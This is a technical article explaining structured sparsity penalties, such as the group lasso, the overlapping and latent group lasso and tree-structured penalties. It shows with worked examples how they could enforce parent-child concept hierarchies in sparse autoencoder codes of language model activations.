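# Structured sparsity priors for recovering hierarchical concepts in neural representations

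## Sparse codes, groups and concept hierarchies

A sparse code represents a signal as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Statisticians and engineers have used sparse codes for decades, and interpretability researchers now use them to find out which concepts a language model represents. The usual methods treat the items as unrelated. Structured sparsity priors are penalties or constraints that instead make coefficients zero or nonzero in groups, according to a known or suspected structure. For example, if one item stands for "dog" and another for "animal", a structured prior can rule out any code that uses "dog" without "animal".

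### Activations as sparse sums

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers at every layer. The vector at one layer for one token is the activation, written x here. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The working hypothesis is that meaning lies in directions instead, and that an activation is roughly a sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present, each scaled by its strength:

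x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, or in short x ≈ Dz

Each direction d is an atom, the matrix D that collects them is the dictionary, and the list of coefficients z is the code. A coefficient and its atom form a feature. A concept is the property of the input that a feature is supposed to track, and a person can describe it in words. The feature that the method computes may not match the concept. The support is the set of nonzero coefficients. For a sentence about somebody's dog, an ideal code over the four concepts animal, pet, dog and wolf would have the support {animal, pet, dog}.

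The usual intuition for expecting z to be sparse, given in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that a whole body of text touches on many concepts but a single piece of it contains few. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. The atoms normally outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and many different codes produce the same x. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature fires with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and clipping the negative values to zero recovers the code exactly. If all three fire equally, the directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input where no features fire.

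With a known dictionary, finding z is called sparse coding. With an unknown one the task is dictionary learning, which minimises the following quantity, summed over many activations, over both D and the codes:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λψ(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, ψ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) also limits the length of every atom to at most one. Otherwise, making the atoms very long and the coefficients tiny would shrink the penalty without making the code any sparser.

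The obvious choice for ψ is the number of non-zero coefficients, written ‖z‖₀ and called L0. Minimising it exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people either search greedily or replace the count with L1, the sum of absolute values ‖z‖₁. L1 is convex, so for a fixed dictionary any local minimum is also global. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that L1 pulls every active coefficient towards zero, whatever its best value, so reported strengths are too low. There is also no formula that predicts how many non-zeros a given λ will produce.

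A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns the dictionary together with a fast way to compute the codes. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function to get z. Its decoder returns Dz plus another bias. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to rebuild the activations well from sparse codes. For scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens.

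*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that an SAE encoder is one step of the proximal gradient method for sparse coding, starting from z = 0 and with trainable matrices in place of the fixed ones. This standard algorithm alternates a gradient step on the reconstruction error with a correction for the penalty. The penalty determines the activation function. L1 on non-negative codes gives a ReLU shifted by λ, which subtracts λ from each score and sets negative results to zero. L0 gives JumpReLU, which keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. A hard limit of k non-zeros gives TopK, which keeps the k largest values. Choosing an activation function therefore means choosing a penalty, and a penalty on groups needs an encoder that thresholds groups.

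### The lasso and the group lasso

The lasso is the L1 problem with D held fixed: minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Statisticians use it for regression, where the columns of D are measured variables and z holds their weights. Suppose for a moment that the atoms are perpendicular and of length one. Write s for the score of an atom, meaning its inner product with x. The solution then treats each coefficient separately, by a rule known as soft-thresholding:

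z = sign(s) · max(|s| − λ, 0)

Scores smaller than λ in size become exactly zero, and the rest move towards zero by λ.

Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, had a problem that the lasso handles badly. A categorical variable with several levels enters a regression as several columns, and it makes little sense to keep some of those columns and drop others. The lasso judges columns one at a time. It often retains more variables than necessary, and its answer can change with the way the analyst happens to code the levels. Their remedy, the group lasso (they credit the penalty itself to Bakin in 1999), divides the coefficients into disjoint groups and minimises

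½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ √p_g ‖z_g‖

where the sum runs over groups, z_g holds the coefficients in group g, p_g is their number, and ‖z_g‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The factor √p_g makes allowance for the size of the group. If every group has one member, the formula is the lasso again. For perpendicular atoms the solution is group soft-thresholding:

z_g = max(1 − λ√p_g / ‖s_g‖, 0) · s_g

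For example, suppose animal and pet form one group, with scores of 3 and 4, and dog and wolf form another, with scores of 1.6 and 0.9. If λ is √2 (about 1.41), the threshold for a group of two is 2. The first group has length 5, so the rule multiplies its scores by 1 − 2/5, which leaves animal at 1.8 and pet at 2.4. The second has length 1.84, which is below the threshold, so both its scores become zero. The plain lasso with the same λ would set only wolf to zero and keep dog at 0.19.

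The atoms in an SAE dictionary can't all be perpendicular, because there are more atoms than dimensions. Yuan and Lin handle the general case by making atoms perpendicular only within each group. They then cycle through the groups, applying the same rule to scores computed from what the other groups leave unexplained.

The exact zeros arise because the penalty uses each group's length rather than its square. Suppose a group is at zero and we move it a tiny distance ε. The reconstruction error falls by at most about ε‖s_g‖, while the penalty rises by ελ√p_g. If ‖s_g‖ is no larger than λ√p_g, no such move lowers the sum of error and penalty, so the group stays at zero. With a squared length, the penalty would rise in proportion to ε², which is negligible next to ε when ε is small, so almost any score would move the group away from zero. In the example, a squared penalty with weight 2 shrinks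 every score to a fifth, leaving dog at 0.32 and wolf at 0.18. With equal weights, squaring also removes the grouping from the formula, because the sum of squared group lengths is just the sum of all squared coefficients (the penalty of ridge regression).

Squaring the whole sum of group lengths, rather than each length, preserves group sparsity. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) notes that the squared and unsquared sums give the same family of solutions at different values of λ. It also notes that the Euclidean length does not favor zeros within a group, so when a group is kept, its members are generally all nonzero.

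### In what sense a penalty is a prior

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over the unknowns before one has seen the data. Suppose x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and z has prior density p(z). The most probable code given x minimises

‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² − log p(z)

and the penalty stands exactly where the negative logarithm of the prior density stands. A Laplace density, proportional to exp(−τ‖z‖₁), yields the lasso with λ = σ²τ. Replace ‖z‖₁ by the weighted sum of group lengths and the result is the group lasso. TopK corresponds to giving no prior weight at all to codes with more than k non-zeros.

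The correspondence is misleading if taken literally, though. A vector drawn from a Laplace density has, with probability one, no zeros in it, and Bach and colleagues add that the lasso is a poor method for estimating vectors that really do come from that density. Some priors do produce true zeros (the "spike and slab" family mixes a lump of probability at zero with a spread-out remainder), but they lead to non-convex problems. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (Starck, Donoho and colleagues, 2013) responds to cosmologists who took the correspondence literally and objected that an L1 penalty contradicts the Gaussian statistics of the cosmic microwave background. Its best counterexample is compressed sensing, where L1 minimisation recovers exactly sparse signals from a small number of random measurements even though a Laplace density describes such signals badly. The word "prior" in "structured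 sparsity prior" is therefore best taken loosely, as a statement of which codes the penalty favours. It takes a separate argument to show that the adequate code with the lowest penalty is the true one.

### Four meanings of recovery

Papers on sparse codes use "recovery" to mean at least four different things. The weakest is good reconstruction, meaning that Dz is close to x. Papers usually measure this by explained variance, which is one for a perfect reconstruction and zero for always predicting the mean.

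Recovering the support requires more than accurate reconstruction, because the right coefficients have to be non-zero. If "pet" contributes little to the activation for a dog sentence, a code with only "animal" and "dog" active reconstructs that activation almost perfectly but has the wrong support.

One can also ask for the right groups, given a list of candidates. With disjoint groups the support settles the matter, because a group is active when any of its members is. Once groups share members, a non-zero coefficient may owe its value to either group, and Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, accordingly treat recovery of the active groups as a separate and stronger notion than recovery of the support. (Finding out what the candidate groups should be is a different problem again.)

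A learned dictionary is right when its atoms match the directions that generated the data, apart from their order, sign and scale. Shi and colleagues stress that a decoder can read feature values accurately from activations even when those activations do not determine the dictionary. They also distinguish recovering the right dictionary from passing a functional test, which involves feeding the reconstruction back into the language model and checking that the model behaves the same.

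Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also learn the correct dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time into artificial activations, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, which picks the largest values across a whole batch of activations instead of within each one, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

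The features in that experiment fired independently, so it tests plain sparsity, not hierarchy. But TopK and BatchTopK aim at the same average sparsity, and the large gap between their results suggests that the form of the constraint can matter a great deal. This gives some reason to try structured constraints. It also means that a structured SAE's explained variance is not evidence that it has found the right concepts. The classical theorems on the lasso and its relatives are of limited help here, because they mostly concern recovering the support or the groups when D is known, and an interpretability researcher starts with only the activations.

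### Hierarchies as rules on supports

A concept hierarchy, for present purposes, is a rule about which supports may occur. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, draw an arrow from each parent to each of its children, forbid the arrows to form a loop, and require that

z_child ≠ 0 implies z_parent ≠ 0

all the way up, so that every ancestor of an active node is active. Equivalently, a zero at the parent forces zeros on everything below it. The rule runs in one direction only. A text can be about animals without being about any particular animal.

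A concept can have at most one parent in a tree, but several in a general directed acyclic graph. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the general graph for SAE features because it fits the semantics better, and leaves out any arrow between two concepts that a longer path already connects.

That convention matters for animal, pet, dog and wolf. If every pet counts as an animal, the arrows from animal to pet, pet to dog and animal to wolf form a tree. But "pet" can also mean the role of being kept for company, which a robot toy can fill, and then pet does not belong under animal. Dog now has two parents, animal and pet, while wolf has only animal, so the graph is not a tree. From here on, the example uses this second reading unless the tree is mentioned. Of the 16 possible supports over four concepts, the tree permits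 seven, and the graph permits those seven plus {pet} alone.

The rule does not constrain the sizes of the coefficients. By default, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data, leaves a child's strength unchanged when its parent is active and sets it to zero otherwise. An optional setting makes the child's strength grow with the parent's. On real data, one can check the rule by measuring activation coverage, the share of a child feature's firings on which the parent also fires. High coverage is weak evidence by itself, because a feature that fires on nearly every token would have high coverage as the parent of almost any feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

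Ordinary sparsity penalties work against the rule that a parent concept is active whenever its child is. Keeping animal and pet active alongside dog uses three non-zeros where one might do. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) connects this conflict with absorption, in which a parent feature fails to fire because the child's atom has taken over its direction. The group lasso with disjoint groups does not resolve the conflict, because a one-way rule needs groups that share members. If animal and dog are in the same group, they are active or inactive together, so a sentence about a wolf, which needs animal, will also activate dog. If they are in separate groups, the penalty does not link them.

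## Two penalties for overlapping groups

Two penalties extend the group lasso to groups that share members. The overlapping group lasso sets whole groups to zero, while the latent group lasso makes whole groups non-zero. With disjoint groups, both reduce to the ordinary group lasso, because turning some groups off is then the same as leaving the others on. The names are easy to confuse. Mairal and colleagues warn that "overlapping groups" can refer to several non-equivalent penalties, and *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, by Obozinski and colleagues, is about the latent version.

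### The formulas, with numbers

The overlapping group lasso keeps the group lasso formula and lets a coefficient appear in several terms:

Ω_overlap(z) = Σ w_g ‖z_g‖

The sum runs over groups, and w_g is a positive weight. The latent group lasso, which Jacob, Obozinski and Vert proposed in 2009, first splits z into one part v_g per group:

Ω_latent(z) = minimum of Σ w_g ‖v_g‖, over all parts v_g that add up to z

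Each v_g must be zero outside its own group. If a coefficient belongs to two groups, its value can come from either part or from both.

In a small example, three coefficients stand for animal, dog and pet, and the groups {1,2} and {2,3} each pair dog with one of its parents. Both groups have weight one. For z = (1, 1, 0), the overlapping penalty is √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41, because dog counts in both groups. The latent penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41, because the first group's part can hold all of z and the second group's part can be zero.

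For z = (1, 1, 1) the overlapping penalty is 2√2 = 2.83. The latent penalty now depends on how we split dog's coefficient. If a goes to the first part and 1 − a to the second, the cost is the length of (1, a) plus the length of (1, 1 − a). Two arrows laid end to end are never shorter than the straight line to their endpoint, which is (2, 1), so the cost is at least √5 = 2.24. It equals √5 when the arrows are parallel, at a = ½. The same argument gives the general formula for these two groups, which Obozinski and colleagues prove:

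Ω_latent(z) = √( z₂² + (|z₁| + |z₃|)² )

We cannot tell from these totals which coefficients will be zero. As with the group lasso, a coefficient stays at exactly zero only if moving it by a small ε raises the penalty in proportion to |ε| rather than ε². At (1, 1, 0), moving pet to ε raises the latent penalty by about 0.71|ε|, so pet stays at zero unless the move improves the fit enough to offset this. The overlapping penalty rises by only ε²/2, so almost any improvement in fit makes pet non-zero. At (1, 0, 0), moving dog to ε raises the overlapping penalty by |ε|, through the group {2,3}, and the latent penalty by ε²/2.

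Both penalties allow the empty and full supports. The only other supports are {1} and {3} for the overlapping group lasso, and {1,2} and {2,3} for the latent group lasso. So only the overlapping group lasso can stop at {animal}, and only the latent group lasso can stop at {animal, dog}.

### The supports that each penalty allows

Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, proved the general rule that the zeros of an overlapping group lasso solution form a union of groups, so the support is the intersection of those groups' complements. This holds with probability one if the data have a continuous distribution, any k atoms are linearly independent, and the solution has fewer than k non-zeros.

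The intersection of any two possible supports is therefore also possible. Jenatton and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing groups from a list of desired supports. It takes the complement of each support, deletes every complement that is a union of smaller ones, and returns the rest as the groups. If the list is closed under intersection, this is the smallest collection of groups that produces it. For example, penalising all initial and final segments of a sequence of variables allows only unbroken runs as supports.

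If the true support is not among the allowed supports, the best one can recover is its hull, the smallest allowed support that contains it.

With the latent group lasso, by contrast, a coefficient can be non-zero as soon as one group that contains it has a non-zero part. Since the Euclidean length does not favour zeros inside a part, the support is in general a union of groups. Obozinski and colleagues tested this on regressions with 82 variables in ten groups of ten, where neighbouring groups shared two variables. The true support was the union of two neighbouring groups, which is not the complement of any union of groups. With 50 samples, the latent group lasso found exactly the right support in up to 92% of runs, depending on λ. The plain lasso never did so with fewer than 100 samples. The test favours the latent penalty because the penalty was given the correct groups.

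Neither penalty can encode the constraint that two concepts exclude each other. The overlapping group lasso always allows the full support, in which every concept is active, because no group has to be zero. The latent group lasso normally allows the union of any group containing dog with any group containing wolf, so both concepts can be active together.

### Dog with both parents, or with either

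For a hierarchy, each group in the overlapping penalty usually consists of a concept and all its descendants. In the running example, the groups are {animal, dog, wolf}, {pet, dog}, {dog} and {wolf}. Their unions give eight sets of zeros, and the complements of these sets are exactly the eight supports that the graph permits. The backward procedure returns the same four groups when it starts from those eight supports.

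The rule that dog requires both parents comes from the same kind of calculation as before. Suppose dog is at 1 and everything else is at zero. Moving animal by a small ε changes the length of {animal, dog, wolf} from 1 to √(1 + ε²), which is negligible, and the same goes for pet and the group {pet, dog}. The parents therefore have no threshold to pass once dog is active. If instead animal and pet are at 1 and dog is at zero, moving dog by ε adds |ε| to the penalty through the group {dog}, so dog needs evidence of its own to become active.

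This argument assumes that coefficients can take either sign. SAE codes are usually non-negative. Under that constraint, a parent whose best value would be negative stays at zero even when its child is active, so an SAE with this penalty could still break the rule.

The latent group lasso can impose the same rule if each group consists of a concept and all its ancestors. *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure* (2020) uses these groups, and Yan and Bien show that ancestor groups under the latent penalty allow the same supports as descendant groups under the overlapping penalty. Here the ancestor groups are {animal}, {pet}, {animal, pet, dog} and {animal, wolf}, and their unions are the graph's eight supports.

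With different groups, the latent penalty can also express a looser rule. *Structured Sparsity* (2015), a survey, describes a version with one group per parent-child pair. In the example the pairs are {animal, dog}, {pet, dog} and {animal, wolf}, so dog can fire with just one of its parents. That seems right for a stray dog, which is an animal but not a pet, and for a robot dog, which is a pet but not an animal. The pairs alone do not allow animal or pet to fire without a child, so one would add {animal} and {pet} as groups. The looser rule permits 11 of the 16 possible supports instead of eight, so it rules out fewer wrong codes.

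No choice of groups gives the overlapping group lasso this "either parent" rule. If it allowed both {animal, dog} and {pet, dog}, it would also have to allow their intersection, {dog}, which has no parent. With descendant groups, it would at best recover the hull of the robot dog's support, {animal, pet, dog}, and so wrongly include "animal".

Using the pairs as groups in the overlapping penalty is even worse, because setting {animal, dog} to zero leaves {pet, wolf}, which includes wolf without its parent, animal. Image researchers ran into the same problem with wavelets. Wavelets describe an image at successive scales, and each coarse coefficient is the parent of finer ones at the same place. *Convex Approaches to Model Wavelet Sparsity Patterns* (2011) starts from the group lasso formula applied directly to parent-child pairs. *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to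 Compressive Imaging* (2012) points out that this formula selects complements of unions of groups, while the application calls for unions of groups, and uses the latent penalty instead.

*Structured Sparsity* also describes "family" groups, each made of a node and all its children. These groups suit wavelets, where the children of a large coefficient all tend to be large too. They would work badly for concepts, because the group {animal, dog, wolf} would activate wolf whenever a sentence about a dog also required animal to be active.

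### Duplicated atoms and the group-support

The latent penalty contains a minimisation inside its definition, but there is a simple way to compute with it. Copy each atom once for every group that contains it, so that each group has its own private copies. The groups no longer overlap, and the ordinary group lasso applies. For the three parent-child pairs, the enlarged dictionary is

[animal, dog | pet, dog | animal, wolf]

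The enlarged dictionary has six columns instead of four. After solving, we add the coefficients of each concept's copies, so dog's coefficient is the sum of its values in the first and second blocks. Obozinski and colleagues use this duplication in their experiments and note that the computer need not store the copied columns. They also caution that recovery theorems for the ordinary group lasso do not apply here, because the enlarged dictionary contains identical columns.

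The group-support is the set of groups that have a non-zero part in the solution. The formula for two groups gives little reason to read this set as an explanation of a feature, for example that dog is active "as a pet" and not "as an animal". When animal and pet are both active, the best decomposition divides dog's coefficient in proportion to the absolute values of the two parents. If animal is at 3 and pet at 1, three quarters of dog's coefficient goes to the animal group, whatever the text is about. If only dog is non-zero, every division gives the same penalty.

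With larger sets of groups, the group-support may not be the smallest set of groups that covers the support. For example, with three coefficients and the groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, any two groups cover the support of z = (1, 1, 1). But the best decomposition uses all three and gives each group the values ½ and ½. Its penalty is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, compared with 2.24 for the best decomposition that uses two groups. This happens because the convex penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors in the decomposition and does not count groups.

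With four coefficients and the groups {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}, the decomposition is never unique when all four coefficients are non-zero. For example, z = (1, 1, 1, 1) can be decomposed over {1,2} and {3,4}, over {1,3} and {2,4}, or as an equal mix of the two, and the penalty is 2.83 in each case. The reported group-support therefore depends on the solver.

Both cycles can occur in concept graphs with one group per arrow. The arrows animal to pet, pet to dog and animal to dog form a cycle of three. Every triangle in a graph without loops has this form, so Grandien and colleagues' convention of dropping an arrow when a longer path already connects its ends removes all of them. The convention does not remove cycles of four. If cat is added as a child of both animal and pet, the four arrows from animal and pet to dog and cat form such a cycle, and a text that mentions both a dog and a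 cat will have no unique group-support.

Obozinski and colleagues conclude that unique decompositions are the exception for general groups, and they define two versions of the group-support that do not depend on the solver. Both are easiest to see through an equivalent formula for the penalty:

Ω_latent(z) = maximum of Σ αᵢzᵢ, subject to ‖α_g‖ ≤ w_g for every group

Here αᵢ is the amount that each unit of coefficient i contributes to the penalty. A group can have a non-zero part only if its constraint is tight, meaning ‖α_g‖ = w_g. The strong group-support contains every group that has a non-zero part in at least one best decomposition. The weak group-support contains, roughly, every group whose constraint is tight. In the cycle of three with z = (2, 1, 1), the best decomposition uses only {1,2} and {1,3}. The constraint for {2,3} is also tight, so that group is in the weak group-support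 but not the strong one. An arbitrarily small change in z can add it to the strong group-support.

### Group weights

Weights correct for differences in group size in the ordinary group lasso, but in the latent group lasso they also determine which supports are possible. A badly chosen weight can make a group redundant, meaning that deleting it would not change the penalty for any code.

The dual form of the penalty shows how this happens. Suppose {animal} and {animal, dog} are both groups. If the weight of {animal} is at least as large as the pair's, its constraint is redundant, because the size of animal's dual variable can't exceed the length of the vector containing both dual variables, which the pair's constraint already bounds. With noisy data, the penalty then almost surely never selects {animal} by itself, so texts about animals in general will also activate dog. A smaller group inside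 a larger one must therefore have a strictly smaller weight.

A group's weight can also be too large. If smaller groups together cover a larger one, and the larger group's squared weight exceeds the sum of their squared weights, using the smaller groups gives a lower penalty and the larger group is redundant. For example, if every coefficient also forms a group of its own with weight 1, a group of k coefficients is redundant once its weight exceeds √k.

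For weights that depend only on size, Obozinski and colleagues combine the two limits into one condition. With w_k as the weight of a group of size k, no group is redundant if, for every k above one,

w_(k−1) < w_k < √(k/(k−1)) · w_(k−1)

So if groups of one have weight 1, pairs need a weight between 1 and 1.41. Weights of the form k^γ satisfy the condition for any γ strictly between 0 and ½. The penalty tends to select large groups when γ is near 0 and small groups when γ is near ½. Some collections of groups don't need the condition, for instance those where each group has a member that belongs to no other group. The condition is necessary if all the subsets of size k − 1 of a group of size k are also groups.

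Avoiding redundancy is not enough to make every union of groups recoverable. Obozinski and colleagues prove that for some collections no fixed weights achieve this. Their example has A = {1,2,3}, B = {3,4} and C = {2,3,4}:

- A code with equal values on 3 and 4 has support B. Since B lies inside C, recovering it requires w_B < w_C.
- A code with a large value on 2 and tiny values on 3 and 4 has support C. Almost all of its length is on coefficient 2, which also belongs to A. If A were cheaper than C, the best decomposition would use A and bring in coefficient 1, so w_A ≥ w_C.
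- A code with a large value on 3 and tiny values on 1 and 2 has support A. By the same reasoning about B, w_A ≤ w_B.

Together these give w_A ≤ w_B < w_C ≤ w_A, which is impossible.

Ancestor groups cannot form this pattern, because a group that contains a concept also contains everything above it. But they have a related problem, which Obozinski and colleagues call domination. Suppose {animal} and {pet} have weight 1 and {animal, pet, dog} has weight 1.3. None of these groups is redundant. Yet for a text about a pet animal that isn't a dog, with animal and pet both at 1, the penalty is 2 with the two small groups and 1.3 × √2 = 1.84 with the large one. The large group is therefore used, and dog can become nonzero with no first-order increase in the penalty. The support {animal, pet} is a union of groups, but the method cannot recover it. The weight of the large group must be at least √2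 to prevent this.

The argument about covers suggests that, for ancestor groups in general, it is sufficient for each group's squared weight to exceed the sum of the squared weights of all the ancestor groups strictly inside it. In a deep graph with many shared parents, though, this rule steeply raises the weights of specific concepts, so the method will miss more of those concepts.

Weights can also be chosen to limit false selections caused by noise. If a group of size k contains no signal and each score has noise variance σ², the squared length of its scores averages kσ², with a standard deviation of about σ²√(2k). With λ set to σ, weights of √(k + c√k) keep the chance of a false selection low at every group size if c is large enough, while weights that grow more slowly do not. The calculation ignores overlaps, which make false selections more likely, and Obozinski and colleagues present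 it only as a heuristic.

They then compared six weightings on simulated regressions. The groups were all runs of 1 to 20 consecutive variables, and the true support was one run of 20 variables and another of 3. The table gives the recovery error, which is the average of the share of true variables missed and the share of false variables included. Each figure uses the best λ and is averaged over 50 repetitions.

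| Weight of a group of size k | 100 samples, 100 variables | 50 samples, 200 variables | 30 samples, 300 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| √k | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.396 |
| √(k + √k) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.369 |
| √(k + 4√k) | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0.218 |
| √(k + 6√k) | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.200 |
| k^¼ | 0.025 | 0.082 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.128 |

The √k weights of the ordinary group lasso do badly throughout. As data become scarcer, the best choice moves towards equal weights, which select only the largest groups. With 30 samples there is too little information to pick out fine structure.

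The choice of λ matters at least as much. In the easiest setting, with weights √(k + 4√k), choosing λ for the best prediction led to about 50 selected variables instead of 23 and a recovery error of 0.176 instead of 0.015. Tuning a structured code by its reconstruction error would probably have a similar effect.

The results on real data are less clear. Obozinski and colleagues predicted whether breast cancers had spread from gene expression in 295 tumours, using known biological pathways as overlapping groups. Across five ways of splitting the data, the classification error was 0.29–0.35 with equal weights, 0.33–0.39 with weights √(k + 4√k), and 0.36–0.42 with the plain lasso. With equal weights, the model selected about 6 to 13 pathways of 14 to 17 genes on average, compared with 31 to 49 pathways of about 5 genes with the size-dependent weights. The errors varied by 0.04 to 0.14 between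 folds, so the ranking is not very reliable. However, the choice of weights clearly changed which pathways a biologist would read about next.

### Extra shrinkage for specific concepts

In the overlapping group lasso, weights serve a different purpose. With descendant groups, a coefficient appears in one term for itself and one for each of its ancestors. Animal is in one group and dog is in three, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient for dog more.

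The smallest case is a single arrow from animal to dog, for which Yan and Bien give exact solutions when the atoms are perpendicular. The overlapping penalty first soft-thresholds dog alone and then shrinks the pair as a group. With scores of 3 for animal and 2 for dog, λ = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the first step reduces dog to 1, and the group step then reduces animal to 2.05 and dog to 0.68. For the same scores and λ, the latent penalty with weight 1 for {animal} and √2 for {animal, dog} gives 2 for animal and 1 for dog.

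For a chain of concepts, each the parent of the next, Yan and Bien prove that the overlapping penalty shrinks deeper concepts more, and that this extra shrinkage grows at least exponentially with the distance between two concepts. The latent penalty shrinks all depths by comparable amounts. They illustrate this with a noise-free chain of 50 coefficients that decline linearly. The latent penalty preserves the straight line, while the overlapping penalty bends it down and sets the deepest coefficients to zero much earlier.

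To an interpretability researcher, this would make "poodle" look weaker than "dog", and "dog" weaker than "animal", partly because of where they sit in the graph. Jenatton and colleagues allow a separate weight for each coefficient within each group. Giving deeper coefficients smaller weights removes most of the distortion but makes the computation harder. Yan and Bien add that the stronger shrinkage can help when the true model is very sparse.

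### Computing costs

Both penalties are convex, so with a fixed dictionary any local minimum is global, and the remaining difficulty is speed. The penalties differ in computation time mainly because of the proximal step, the part of the proximal gradient method that accounts for the penalty.

When the descendant groups come from a tree, a single pass over the groups computes the overlapping penalty's proximal step exactly. One pass is not enough when a concept has two parents, and Mairal and colleagues list two alternatives. One replaces each group's Euclidean length with its largest absolute value, which turns the step into a network flow problem with efficient algorithms. The other gives each group its own copy of its coefficients and gradually forces the copies to agree. General-purpose solvers also work, but Jenatton and colleagues put their running time on the order of p^3.5 + G^3.5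 for p coefficients and G groups, which is far too slow for a dictionary of tens of thousands of atoms.

Combettes, McDonald and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning with Optimal Interpolation Norms* that the latent penalty has no closed form in general. In some special cases, such as when every set of up to k coefficients is a group, it can be computed in a finite number of steps. Yan and Bien found an exact method for chains. For a general graph, they divide the concepts into chains, with each concept in exactly one chain, and cycle through them. This works best when a few long chains cover the graph.

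For general graphs, the basic methods do the same amount of work per cycle under either penalty, equal to the sum of the group sizes. In the running example, the descendant groups have 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 members and the ancestor groups have 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7. The totals always agree because both count the pairs of a concept and one of its ancestors, with each concept counted as its own ancestor. Using one group per parent-child arrow gives a total of only two members per arrow, which can be far smaller in a deep graph.

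The duplication trick is useful for SAEs because it turns the proximal step into ordinary group soft-thresholding on the enlarged dictionary, with no inner loop. An SAE encoder amounts to one such step from zero, so a latent-group encoder could compute the usual scores, threshold each group by its length and add up the copies. It would need a smaller step size because the copies accumulate. One step does not solve the full problem, so the support rules above would hold only approximately. An exact solution would require repeated steps for every token, and Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens.

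## Tree-structured group lasso

The overlapping group lasso is much easier to compute when the hierarchy is a tree, because any two descendant groups are then either disjoint or nested. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, call such groups tree-structured. The penalty is

Ω_tree(z) = Σ wⱼ ‖z_T(j)‖

where T(j) contains concept j and all its descendants. If we leave pet out of the running example, we get a tree in which animal is the parent of both dog and wolf. With unit weights, its penalty is the length of (animal, dog, wolf) plus |dog| plus |wolf|.

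The definition also covers several separate trees, and nodes that hold several atoms or none. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that the definition includes the sparse group lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the ordinary group lasso. In its tree, each group is a parent node with no atom of its own, and the group's members are the children.

*The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection* (Zhao, Rocha and Yu, 2009) introduced the penalty for regressions with interaction terms. An interaction describes how the effect of one variable depends on another, and statisticians usually include it only if the model contains both variables. Each interaction therefore has two parents, so these hierarchies are not trees, but the groups are built the same way. In a simulated regression with four variables and some strong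 interactions, the lasso selected interactions before the variables they involve, while the penalty with descendant groups selected the variables first.

### Why an active child activates its parent

Let a be the coefficient of animal and c the coefficient of dog, with wolf at zero. The penalty is then

√(a² + c²) + |c|

If dog is inactive, the penalty is |a|, whose slope changes suddenly at a = 0. This kink can keep animal at exactly zero. If dog is active, the penalty is smooth at a = 0, so moving a slightly away from zero barely increases the penalty, as in the earlier calculation.

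If the penalty has no kink at zero, the coefficient for "animal" can stay at zero only if the reconstruction error is also flat there. That requires the atom for "animal" to be exactly perpendicular to the part of the activation that the code leaves unexplained. Even a tiny correlation between the two makes the coefficient non-zero, and with continuous noise the probability that they are exactly perpendicular is zero.

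Zhao and colleagues prove the general version, which places two conditions on the groups. Every group that contains the parent must also contain the child, which removes the parent's kink. At least one group must contain the child without the parent, which preserves the child's kink and lets animal be active while dog stays at zero.

Whether the penalty enforces the rule also depends on the norm used within each group. If we replace the Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values, the penalty becomes |a| + 2|c|. This is a lasso that penalizes dog twice as heavily as animal, and it doesn't enforce the rule because it has a kink at a = 0 for every value of c. If we use the largest absolute value instead, the penalty is max(|a|, |c|) + |c|, which doesn't change with a until |a| exceeds |c|. This norm therefore enforces the rule, as the Euclidean length does.

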